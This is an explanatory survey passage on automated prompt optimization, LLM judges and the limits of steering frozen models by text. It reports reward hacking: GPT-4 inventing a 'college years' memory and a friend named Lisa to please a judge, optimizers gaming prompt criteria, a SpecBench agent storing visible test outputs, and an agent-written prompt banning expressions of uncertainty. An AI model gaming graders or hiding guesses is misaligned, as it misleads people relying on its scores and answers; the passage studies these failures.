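
### Which answers a revision fixes and breaks

An average gain of a few points can hide many changes in individual answers. Mitra and Mahmud tracked these changes as GPT-5, with no special training, revised prompts for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini for up to three rounds. GPT-5 read every right and wrong answer on a working set of questions. From the second round on, it also saw which answers its last revision had fixed or broken, including those on the validation set. Each revision became the starting point for the next, even if it had lowered accuracy.

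Adding up their results for seven runs, on competition math, privacy, instruction following and hearsay, gives these totals:

| Round | Working set: fixed | Working set: broken | Validation set: fixed | Validation set: broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 31 | 18 | 27 | 12 |
| 2 | 14 | 19 | 18 | 6 |
| 3 | 16 | 18 | 8 | 15 |

On both sets, the first revision fixed more answers than it broke, and the third broke more than it fixed. Nine of the 20 individual revisions broke more answers on the working set than they fixed.

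The final prompts also fixed some test answers and broke others. On hearsay, GPT-4o mini's final prompt fixed eight of 49 answers and broke nine, so the number of correct answers fell by only one even though 17 answers changed. On other tasks, gains far outnumbered losses. GPT-4.1 mini gained 12 correct answers and lost two on IFBench, and it gained ten and lost none on a task that involves removing private details from requests.

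Some answers change by chance even when the prompt stays the same. When Mitra and Mahmud ran an unchanged IFBench prompt twice with GPT-4o mini, one of 42 answers changed. An edited prompt changed ten, so most of those changes probably came from the edit.

To test whether knowing which answers a revision broke helps GPT-5, they ran the hearsay task with and without that information. GPT-5's edits changed 3.1 answers on the working set per round with the information and 5.2 without it. The net gain was about the same, at 0.3 answers with it and 0.2 without, and test accuracy fell by more than five points in both cases.

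This is a practical reason to keep old versions of a prompt and to check each revision on questions that weren't used to write it. Over the 17 runs that ended with an edited prompt, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on the validation questions and by 5.2 on the test questions. RLPE's results, including its 9.6-point gain, are averages, so they don't show how many previously correct answers its revisions made wrong.

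### A prompt that forbids uncertainty

Singhal and colleagues published one prompt that RLPE's agent wrote during training on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Under the heading "NO GUESSING", the frozen model is "strictly forbidden from using words or phrases indicating uncertainty." The banned phrases include "I think", "probably" and "maybe". The last rule in the prompt is "Assume every problem is solvable."

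This may well help on the benchmark. The prompt also bans "it's too complex" and requires the model to analyze a problem further when it gets stuck, so the ban could keep it from giving up early and guessing. But a model can obey the ban by guessing without admitting it, and someone who relied on the answer would then have no warning that it was a guess.

The scorer checks only whether the final answer is correct, so a wrong answer scores zero whether it is confident or hesitant. Admitting ignorance also scores zero, while a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this as a general problem with benchmarks, which reward guessing over "I don't know".

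This is a single example, and Singhal and colleagues don't report how often the agent wrote such rules, whether this one raised accuracy or whether it made the frozen model overconfident. In Gao and colleagues' AIME experiments, the best prompt, which produced the 54.0% score, instead requires the frozen model to write out its "confusion, doubts" and dead ends as it works. A score based only on accuracy can therefore favor a prompt that brings out doubts or one that suppresses them, depending on which gets more answers right.

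Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026) also scored confidence. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, they had a frozen GPT-4.1 state its confidence in each answer, and a second model revised the prompt after reading about wrong answers and misplaced confidence. They measured confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and a model that always claims to be certain gets a score equal to its error rate.

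On questions that require combining facts from several texts, GPT-4.1 started at 55.5% accuracy with a Brier score of 0.438, almost as bad as the 0.445 it would have got by always claiming certainty. After GPT-5 revised the prompt, accuracy was 68.4% and the Brier score was 0.241. Constant certainty at that accuracy would have given 0.316, so GPT-4.1's confidence estimates had improved along with its answers. When the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite revised the prompt instead, accuracy rose to 64.6%, but the Brier score was 0.346, barely better than the 0.354 for constant certainty.

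## A text editor and its judge: when the score rises and quality does not

An essay has no answer key, so an automatic system usually needs a language model, called a judge, to score it. Revision can raise the score by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of improving the text, a problem known as reward hacking. Other kinds of scorer can be wrong too. EAGLE's encoder, for instance, may assign an inaccurate embedding to a description unlike those it trained on.

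### One model as author and judge

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested this on 23 human-written personal essays for college applications. A judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 on qualities such as style, depth, detail and grammar, and suggested improvements. An author then rewrote the essay and the judge scored the new version, five times in all.

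Pan and colleagues used the same model as author and judge, with different instructions for each role. They used GPT-3.5 in one set of runs and GPT-4 in another. No weights changed, and there was no trained agent, because the judge wrote the advice as well as the scores. The author and the judge each received either one or three earlier rounds of their exchange, which made four combinations and 92 series of rewrites per model.

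Pan and colleagues also paid 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays using the same rubric. Three people scored each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same series. An "offline" copy of the judge also scored each version without seeing the earlier ones, and its scores did not influence the rewriting.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the rewrites much higher than the raters did. In the last round, the raters' scores fell while the judge's stayed level. The offline judge was the same model but took no part in the exchange, and its scores stayed close to the raters'. So the inflation came largely from the judge taking part in the exchange, not just from how GPT-3.5 scores essays in general.

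The gap was clear when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of a model reading the same history start to misread the rubric in the same way. With only 23 essays, though, the test could easily have missed a real gap.

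The problem was milder with GPT-4, where human scores lagged behind the judge's in the middle rounds but rose later. With GPT-3.5, both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar. For the other qualities, human scores stopped rising after the first rewrite or fell in the last few rewrites.

### What the rewrites looked like

One of the original essays is about a student whose choral speaking team doesn't turn up for practice. It ends with the joke "Oh, and did I mention that we got into the top 3?" GPT-3.5's judge gave the essay five scores that average 5.8. The five rewrites averaged 7.6, 8.6, 8.0, 8.6 and 8.0.

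The second rewrite adds general remarks about leadership after the joke. The third is identical to the second, yet the judge lowered its score for detail from 9 to 7. The fourth deletes the joke and adds more general remarks, and the judge raised its style score from 8 to 9.

Another essay offers advice on being happy. The judge suggested adding personal examples, so GPT-4 made up a memory from "my college years", even though the essay was for a college application. The judge's score for depth rose from 7 to 9. In the next rewrite, GPT-4 added a friend named Lisa, a successful lawyer who has "learned to dance in the rain".

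### Newer models

Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, ran a similar loop with seven models much newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model wrote a project consisting of code and a short paper, then revised it twice after reading a grader's scores and comments. Every model graded its own projects and those of the other six.

The average score rose from 59% to 76%, gaining 13 points in the first revision and 5 in the second. In the last round, 51% of the score changes were no bigger than the differences between a grader's repeated scores for the same project.

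Models scored their own final projects about 9 points higher than the other graders did. The difference was 37 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored its own work 7 points lower than the others did. The models that graded their own work leniently also tended to grade other models' work leniently, so the difference isn't purely favoritism.

Much of the improvement didn't depend on the grader's feedback. Final projects averaged 78% when the models revised with feedback and 74% when they revised without it. These averages exclude the scores that models gave their own projects. They also exclude Haiku 4.5, which often made up its data and needed a grader to point this out.

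Alexander didn't have people grade the projects, so it is hard to tell how much they really improved. But he planted seven faults, one at a time, in a project with a high score. Only one, replacing the real data with simulated data, lowered the scores substantially.

Judges also differ from people on creative writing. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), the judge chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while people chose it 55.2% of the time. The judge also tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences.

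### Why the winner's score is too high

Even with an unbiased judge, the text that scores highest out of many tends to be worse than its score suggests. Suppose the texts' true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the judge's score is the true quality plus an independent random error with the same distribution. The highest-scoring of 100 texts then has an expected score of about 3.5 but an expected quality of only about 1.8.

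The winning text usually comes first partly because it is good and partly because the judge's error happened to favor it. For a text with score s,

E[quality | score = s] = s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Both variances are 1 here, so the expected quality is half the score. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and the highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The selected text therefore has an expected score of 2.5 × 1.41 = 3.5 and an expected quality of about 1.8. With a perfect judge, the expected quality would be 2.5.

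A prompt can also score highest partly by luck. Gao and colleagues found that on competition math, prompts' scores varied more because of randomness in the frozen model's answers than because of real differences between the prompts. In that case, less than half of the winning prompt's lead would come from its being a better prompt.

More search still improves quality in this example. With 1,000 texts, the winner's expected score rises to 4.6 and its expected quality to 2.3. The gap between them also grows, from 1.8 to 2.3, so the score increasingly overstates the improvement.

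Some errors in a judge's scores don't affect the choice of text. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a judge that adds the same amount to every score still ranks the texts correctly.

### When the search finds a flaw

The outcome is much worse if the judge consistently overrates a certain kind of text. Suppose that one text in 1,000 contains a phrase that always earns a score of 10, although such texts are only average in quality. The judge is otherwise the same as before:

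| Texts searched | Score without the flaw | Quality without the flaw | Score with the flaw | Quality with the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

There is a 10% chance that at least one of 100 texts contains the phrase. Among 10,000, at least one almost certainly does, and the winning text is then no better on average than one picked at random.

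*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) similarly reports that when a program picked the highest-scoring of several answers to school math problems, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of answers grew. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which such a decline must eventually happen.

A trained agent can find a flaw in the judge sooner than random search, because each high-scoring attempt makes similar attempts more likely. Written feedback can also lead directly to the flaw, since it describes what the judge rewards. In a commercial document-review system that Wahi describes, one prompt change introduced vocabulary that the system's judge favored. This raised the judge's acceptance rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at finding defects.

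The same kind of search can produce harmful outputs if someone aims it at them or corrupts the scores.

### How often optimized prompts game their criteria

In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), who later built RLPE, measured how often this happens to prompts. They used 148 requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. GPT-4o had failed each request at least once in 20 tries. An optimizer, guided by a judge instead of the checking program, rewrote each request to make GPT-4o's responses more reliable.

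In PrefPO, the judge compares the responses to two prompts without seeing the prompts themselves, and the optimizer then rewrites the losing prompt. PrefPO-Minimal also instructs the optimizer to change as little as possible. Another model then looked for prompts that gamed the criteria:

| Method | Prompts flagged as gaming (%) | Prompts that passed all 20 tries (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original prompts | 12.8 | 0 (by selection) |
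| TextGrad | 86 | 84.5 |
| PrefPO | 37 | 82.4 |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 31 | 75.7 |

The original prompts can't contain any gaming, so the 12.8% that were flagged are presumably false alarms, and the other rates are probably too high as well. Nobody checked the flags by hand. The difference between TextGrad and PrefPO is still large, especially since they passed about equally often.

Some of the gaming was fairly mild. TextGrad changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65", which satisfies the original request but restricts the response needlessly. It also banned words that the request allowed. Singhal and colleagues suggest that PrefPO does this less because it rewrites only the losing prompt, so tricks have less chance to build up. They didn't test that explanation separately.

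### Answer keys and tests

When a task has correct answers, grading against an answer key avoids the judge's errors. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen model to produce math answers that the same model, acting as judge, would accept. Unlike the essay experiment, this changed the model's weights. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%, which was low because Zhou had suppressed the model's reasoning. Training with an answer key instead produced no such inflation and raised accuracy by about three points.

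An answer key can itself be wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports that an incorrect label led an optimizer to delete correct rules from a prompt. A key also covers only the final answer, so scoring against it couldn't penalize RLPE's prompt for forbidding expressions of uncertainty.

Tests for computer programs leave gaps too. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents one set of tests and kept another hidden. In one run, the agent was supposed to write a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run. The search found a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later selected a program that looked up stored outputs for the visible tests instead, because that program passed 97% of them. The selected program passed none of the hidden tests.

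Adding harder visible tests shrank the gap between visible and hidden scores from 35 points to 9 for a database program, but widened it by 25 points for the compiler. Stronger models had smaller gaps on average, though none eliminated them.

### Several judges, or a better one

In the example with normal distributions, averaging the scores of three judges with independent errors would raise the winner's expected quality from 1.8 to 2.2. If all three made the same errors, it would stay at 1.8.

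Judges share many errors. Zhou showed the wrong answers to judges from three model families and counted those that all three accepted. That share rose from 44% before training to 55% afterward, although training had used only one of the judges. A larger Qwen judge, with 14 billion weights, accepted 57% of the wrong answers before training and 77% afterward.

A judge from another model family is still a useful check for quirks of the original judge. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), the proposed method's prompts kept their lead over a rival method's when judges from other families scored the outputs. This makes the original judge's quirks a less likely explanation for the lead, but all the judges could still share a bias.

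A stronger judge may be harder to exploit. *RLSR* (2025) reports that agents quickly learned to exploit small judges, while GPT-4o was resistant to exploitation. The largest judge in Zhou's experiment was far smaller than today's leading models, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The best remedy Zhou found was to have the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was checking. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. Merely telling the judge to recompute the answer did not produce a similar drop. The method depends on the judge's ability to solve the problem, and it doesn't carry over to essays, which have no single right version.

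### KL penalties and stopping early

A KL penalty makes it harder for an agent to concentrate on a rare trick. Suppose a trick has a probability of 0.001 under the reference policy and scores 1 point more than anything else. With a penalty weight of α = 0.1, the best policy under the penalty uses the trick 96% of the time. With α = 0.4, it uses it only about 1% of the time. But the penalty would equally limit a text that really was better, if it had the same probability and score.

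The KL penalty also applies to the agent's text, not to the frozen model's output. Wahi notes that a one-line instruction can change a model's behavior a lot, while a long addition may change very little. A KL penalty would have had no effect in the essay experiment because no policy was being trained.

Stopping early would have helped GPT-3.5's essays, since most of what people considered an improvement came from the first rewrite. But the judge's score may keep rising or level off after quality has started to fall, so finding the right point to stop requires some other measure of quality.

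Some reward hacking also happens right away. In an earlier study of programs for graphics chips, Zhao and colleagues looked for changes that improved speed in the agent's test but not in realistic use. The rate of such changes was 26.4% after 10 steps and 57.8% after 100. They also had the agents review their own work for signs of reward hacking whenever the test score improved. With this review, the overall rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% for the graphics programs but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm-design problems.

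*From Curiosity to Caution* proposes lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers, because a scorer is more likely to be wrong about them. With this change, accuracy kept improving as the number of answers grew. The approach would suit EAGLE less well, because EAGLE is supposed to find movies unlike existing ones.

### Fresh human ratings

New ratings of the winning text avoid the selection error, because the new raters' mistakes did not affect which text was chosen. In the example with 100 texts and no flaw, the new ratings would average about 1.8 instead of 3.5. If someone then uses these ratings to choose among many texts, the error returns.

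People are too slow and expensive to score every attempt during training. Pan and colleagues needed more than 2,700 ratings to evaluate rewrites of 23 essays, while one RLPE training run involved 12,800 attempts at writing a prompt. Raters also disagree. When Singhal and colleagues had people rate how readable and maintainable prompts were, agreement was only 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

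People can be fooled as well. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes research in which training on human feedback made models more persuasive, so people accepted wrong answers more often. People also can't detect some faults from the finished text alone. Those who scored the essay on happiness, for example, couldn't tell that GPT-4 had made up Lisa.

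## How far text can move a frozen model

Even with a perfect scorer, an agent can't get every desired output from a frozen model. For some outputs, there may be no text that makes the model produce them often enough to be useful.

### Reachable outputs

An output is reachable if some allowed text makes the frozen model produce it with useful probability. The definition needs a threshold because, as Wahi points out, a language model normally gives every sequence of tokens a probability above zero, even sequences that nobody would see in a billion tries. Restrictions on the allowed text, such as a limit of ten tokens or a rule that prompts must be ordinary English, can also make some outputs unreachable.

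The prompt "Reply with the number 42" will get almost any chat model to write 42, but an agent can use it to solve a problem only if it already has 42 as the answer. Otherwise, success depends on how often the frozen model produces the right answer from prompts that the agent can write without having that answer.

### Why one round cannot beat the best prompt

Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Pro*, write the output of the combined system as

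π̃(y | x) = Σ ρ(x′ | x) · π_F(y | x′)

where x is the question, x′ is the prompt the agent writes, ρ is the agent's policy and π_F is the frozen model. The sum runs over all prompts. The probability of an answer y is therefore an average of its probabilities under the different prompts, weighted by how often the agent writes each one.

Suppose the frozen model answers a question correctly 70% of the time with prompt A and 40% of the time with prompt B. An agent that writes A 90% of the time and B otherwise gets 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 40% = 67%. Training can raise this to at most 70%, by making the agent always write A. In a single round, no policy can achieve higher expected accuracy than the best prompt available for that question.

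The limit applies to each question separately, so guidance tailored to each question can still beat the best static prompt. In the earlier example, one prompt suits algebra and another suits geometry. Each averages 60%, but an agent that picks the right prompt for each problem averages 80%.

Training the frozen model's weights can raise the probability of an answer directly. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 1%, and the best prompt raises that to 5%. A prompt-writing agent then can't get above 5% in one round. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, and a score of 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others, the ideal trained model gives the right answer 99.6% of the time.

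Real training may fall far short of this ideal, because it can reinforce only answers that the model samples. If the right answer has a probability of 1%, 92% of groups of eight attempts don't contain it, and those groups give GRPO no training signal. Wahi notes that a search over a larger set of policies can miss a good policy that a narrower search finds quickly. Prompt search can therefore beat weight training in practice, even where weight training could in principle do more.

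### What more rounds add

In a second round, the agent can use the frozen model's first output. If each edit has a 0.6 probability of repairing a bad text and never damages a good one, five rounds will repair a bad text with probability 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 0.99.

Now suppose that an edit also damages a good text with probability 0.2. If p is the probability that the text is good, the next round changes it to

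0.8p + 0.6(1 − p)

The share of good texts, p, stops changing when revision damages as many texts as it repairs, at 0.2p = 0.6(1 − p), which gives p = 0.75. Further rounds still replace some good texts with bad ones and some bad texts with good ones, without any improvement on average.

An agent that recognizes a good text can stop and keep it. With perfect recognition, the success rate after five rounds is 0.99 again. The last column of the table is for an agent that checks the text after each edit, stops if it judges the text good, and is right 90% of the time about both good and bad texts:

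| Rounds | No damage | Damage, no stopping | Damage, stopping with 90% accurate checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Much of the benefit comes from checking each attempt. Five fresh attempts, each with a 0.6 chance of success, would also give a 0.99 chance of at least one success, and the agent could use it if it could recognize it. Editing has an advantage over starting again when it can preserve partial progress, as with a program that passes all but one of its tests.

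In the model, the chance of repair stays constant, but CTRL's gains faded faster than they would with a constant chance. More rounds won't help if no available instruction can repair a text.

### Which tokens short prompts can force

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, took the idea of a reachable set from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer systems such as aircraft. They tested three open models, the largest with 40 billion weights, on Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens. For each passage, they picked a target token and searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens that would make the target the most likely next token.

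Prompts could force the token that actually came next in the article at least 97% of the time, and targets among the model's 75 most likely next tokens at least 85% of the time. For targets drawn from the whole range of likelihoods, the success rate with Falcon-7b was 46%. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

These figures are minimums, since a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. But they are for a single token, and an agent usually needs a whole answer. Even the most likely token may have a low probability, so a model that samples at random may produce a different one. For prompts of four or more tokens, the search also used the model's gradients, which customers of a closed model can't get.

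Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit for one self-attention layer, the part of a language model where tokens exchange information. The layer's output combines a contribution from the prompt with one from the fixed text. If the fixed text pushes the output away from the target, the prompt has to cancel that push. A prompt of k tokens can't do so if

size of the push > k · γ

where γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the largest allowed token vectors. If the push is 3.2 and γ is 0.5, no prompt of six tokens or fewer can work. A prompt of seven might, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Real models have many such layers with other calculations in between, so the theorem doesn't give a limit for a whole model.

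### How much a prompt can hold

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts, while 200 yes-or-no questions have about 10⁶⁰ possible lists of answers. If the frozen model gives the same answers whenever it gets the same prompt, ten-token prompts can produce at most about one in 10¹³ of those lists.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves a related limit for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The number of arbitrary question-and-answer pairs that a prompt can teach grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. Past that limit, the share of possible answer lists that any prompt can produce falls exponentially. The limit also holds for soft prompts, which use trainable vectors instead of words.

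Most tasks aren't lists of arbitrary pairs, and a short instruction such as "Answer in ten words" can cover any number of questions. An agent that writes guidance for each query can also avoid much of the problem by storing many facts in its own weights and passing on only the relevant one, as Advisor Models did with users' preferences.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that prompts made of ordinary tokens can let some transformers solve tasks with arbitrarily long answers more accurately than they could without a prompt. The length of these prompts is a fixed fraction of the answer's length. The result holds only for particular transformers, so it doesn't establish that a given commercial model would benefit.

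### Choosing a familiar task or learning a new one

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a prompt as evidence about which task the model faces. They trained small networks to predict coin flips, with a randomly chosen bias for the coin in each sequence. After n flips with h heads, the ideal prediction for another head is

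(h + 1) / (n + 2)

A prompt can adapt this predictor to a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. After a prompt of 98 flips, 19 of them heads, it predicts heads with probability 20/100, and the next few flips barely change this probability.

No prompt can make the predictions ideal if the coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 20% of the time or one that does so 80% of the time. The ideal predicted chance of another head is 68% after one head and 80% after ten in a row. Without a prompt, the predictor gives 67% and 92%. A prompt of five heads and five tails lowers the 92% to 73%, but it also lowers the 67% to 54%. Any balanced prompt makes the predictor respond less to the first head, and an unbalanced one favors one of the coins from the start.

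Even soft prompts couldn't fully solve this problem, but training the weights could. Genewein and colleagues also argue that prompts can't teach a model a task that requires substantially new behavior, though they acknowledge that it is hard to say what counts as new for a leading language model. Unlike the coin-flip networks, such a model can also read a description of the two coins, so the example doesn't show that prompts would fail for it.

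### Reaching a target in conversation

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, test reachability by sampling. They divide the possible results into N ranges and count a range as reachable if it comes up with probability of at least p. To find all such ranges with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

m ≥ max( N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) )

samples. With ten ranges, p = 0.05 and 95% confidence, that is 104 samples. This works for any model, but only for the distribution of prompts that the experimenter samples. A range that never comes up might still be reachable with a different kind of prompt.

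In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked a frozen model for stories with a given level of formality, from 0 to 1. A separate model scored each story, and an automatic message then gave the frozen model the requested level and the level it had produced. They repeated this over five rounds with three models of 3 to 4 billion weights each.

Without worked examples, none of the models could reach every level from at least 90% of the starting texts. With five examples in the first prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could do so by the fifth round, but SmolLM3-3B could not. Although the feedback was accurate, the models often overshot the target instead of settling on it.

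A model that can produce every level can still fail to produce the one requested. Qwen models with up to 14 billion weights covered more levels as they got larger, but the largest still missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for levels chosen at random. Gemma3-4B was poor at matching formality but almost perfect at producing odd or even numbers.

Cheng and colleagues used fixed messages, but a trained agent could learn to compensate for a model's errors. If requests for 0.3 usually produce 0.5, the agent can request 0.3 when the target is 0.5. This would make the results more accurate, but the agent still couldn't reach a level that no message produces.

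### The gap between prompting and fine-tuning

Align-Pro compares a prompted model with one whose weights have been trained on the same score. Suppose the frozen model scores 0.50 alone, 0.70 with the agent and 0.80 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning gains 0.30 and the agent recovers 0.20 of that, leaving a gap of 0.10. Trivedi and colleagues prove that, for the best agent under a KL penalty,

gap ≤ r_max · D₁ + r_max · D₂ − λ · K

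Here r_max is the highest possible score, and D₁ measures how much the outputs of the fine-tuned and frozen models differ. D₂ measures how much the frozen model's outputs change when the untrained agent rewrites its prompts. K is the KL divergence between the trained and untrained agents, and λ is the strength of the agent's KL penalty.

With r_max = 1, D₁ = 0.4, D₂ = 0.2 and λK = 0.1, the gap is at most 0.5. The true gap could be much smaller, or even negative, because fine-tuning also has a KL penalty and so doesn't simply maximize the score. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that a limited change in the agent might be enough to match fine-tuning. But the best agent never incurs a penalty larger than its improvement in score, so λK can be large only if much better prompts exist, and the theorem doesn't show that they do.

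Trivedi and colleagues also trained small agents with PPO to rewrite prompts for frozen models with 7 or 8 billion weights. GPT-4 compared answers to the rewritten and original prompts, using 100 examples for each of 12 combinations of agent, frozen model and dataset. On average, it rated the answers to the rewritten prompts better in 58% of comparisons and worse in 29%. A separate reward model gave these answers average scores close to those of the fine-tuned models. The researchers didn't test an untrained agent, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from training and how much from having a second model rewrite the prompt.

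### GEPA compared with training the weights

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA's prompt search with GRPO on the open model Qwen3 8B, and GEPA performed better. They used GRPO to change the weights of the model doing the task. RLPE and Advisor Models instead use GRPO to train the agent that writes the text, so GEPA's lead is not evidence against them.

GRPO used 24,000 runs on every task. The scores are out of 100:

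| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Runs used by GEPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding articles to check a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench (exact requirements) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA (keeping private details out of requests) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
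| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

Almost all of GEPA's six-point average lead over GRPO comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four tasks, its average lead is less than one point. For HotpotQA and HoVer, GEPA's written feedback lists the relevant articles that the model hasn't yet found, while GRPO gets only a score. GEPA may therefore have scored higher because it had more information, rather than because revising prompts works better than training weights on these tasks.

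GRPO won on AIME by six points. With only 30 problems, that is a difference of about two problems per run.

The abstract of the GEPA paper says that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO. This matches the result on IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. But that prompt could only be identified as the best when the search ended, after 3,593 runs. Counting complete searches, GRPO used about six times as many runs as GEPA on average.

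The GRPO runs used LoRA and small training sets, with 150 questions for several tasks and only 45 for AIME. Agrawal and colleagues tried several settings by hand, but they trained all the weights only on a simplified version of HoVer, where GEPA's lead was similar. Larger training sets might help GRPO more than GEPA, since a prompt can hold only a limited amount of what is learned.

### Later tests of GEPA

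Later results for GEPA vary widely. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8%. Part of the gain came from rules about answer format, such as giving exact values instead of decimals, which made answers that had been close match the answer key. The result comes from a single search, so another run might do better or worse.

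*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an effort to make Qwen3-8B endorse people's actions about as often as human advisers did. After about 8,000 scored calls, GEPA had not found a prompt better than the original. This suggests that some behaviors are hard to change with instructions, though a different search might have succeeded.

*Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) gave several methods the same fixed set of data. GEPA raised the original prompt's score on ALFWorld's household chores from 56.7 to 74.0 but lowered it on a telecom customer-service benchmark from 19.2 to 17.5. A coding agent that read the data and wrote a prompt in one pass scored 83.3 on ALFWorld and 39.2 on the telecom benchmark. GEPA's low telecom score therefore came from its search rather than from a limit on what prompts could do.

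A longer prompt can also be too specific. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt for command-line tasks grew from 5 lines to 103 after one set of tasks and 195 after another. The 103-line prompt contained details that seemed specific to the first set, and it hurt performance on later tasks.

In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a GEPA prompt developed with DeepSeek-V3.2 raised that model's algebra score from 91.7% to 100%. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with a handwritten prompt than with GEPA's on both algebra and science questions. By contrast, in GEPA's original tests, prompts from Qwen3 8B transferred well to GPT-4.1 mini.

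These experiments test how reliable GEPA is, but they don't repeat its comparison with GRPO. Wahi cites work by Chang and Chen (2026) that comes closer to doing so. In that work, a simpler prompt search was competitive, and GRPO did better on some tasks.

### When to change the weights

Text is usually enough when the frozen model can already do the work but lacks an instruction, a few facts or a reliable procedure. Text helps less when the model already knows the material, as with Advisor Models on math. Changing the weights makes more sense when the right behavior stays rare under every prompt tried, or when the task depends on more unrelated facts than a prompt can hold. EAGLE's agent faces the first problem if no edit instruction produces the kind of movie it needs.

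Sampling can help decide whether to train the model's weights. If the right answer appears 30% of the time and a test can recognize it, five attempts will find it with probability 0.83, so training may be unnecessary. If it doesn't appear in 300 attempts with varied prompts, its probability under that mix of prompts is probably below 1%. Someone might still find a better prompt, but reinforcement learning on the weights would also start with very few successes to reinforce. If correct answers are available, training the model to imitate them would be a better first step.

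People with access to the weights can also combine the two approaches. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) describes training a model's weights under several system prompts at once, while the model uses the same runs to revise those prompts. Training under several prompts is meant to keep the weights from depending too heavily on any one of them.
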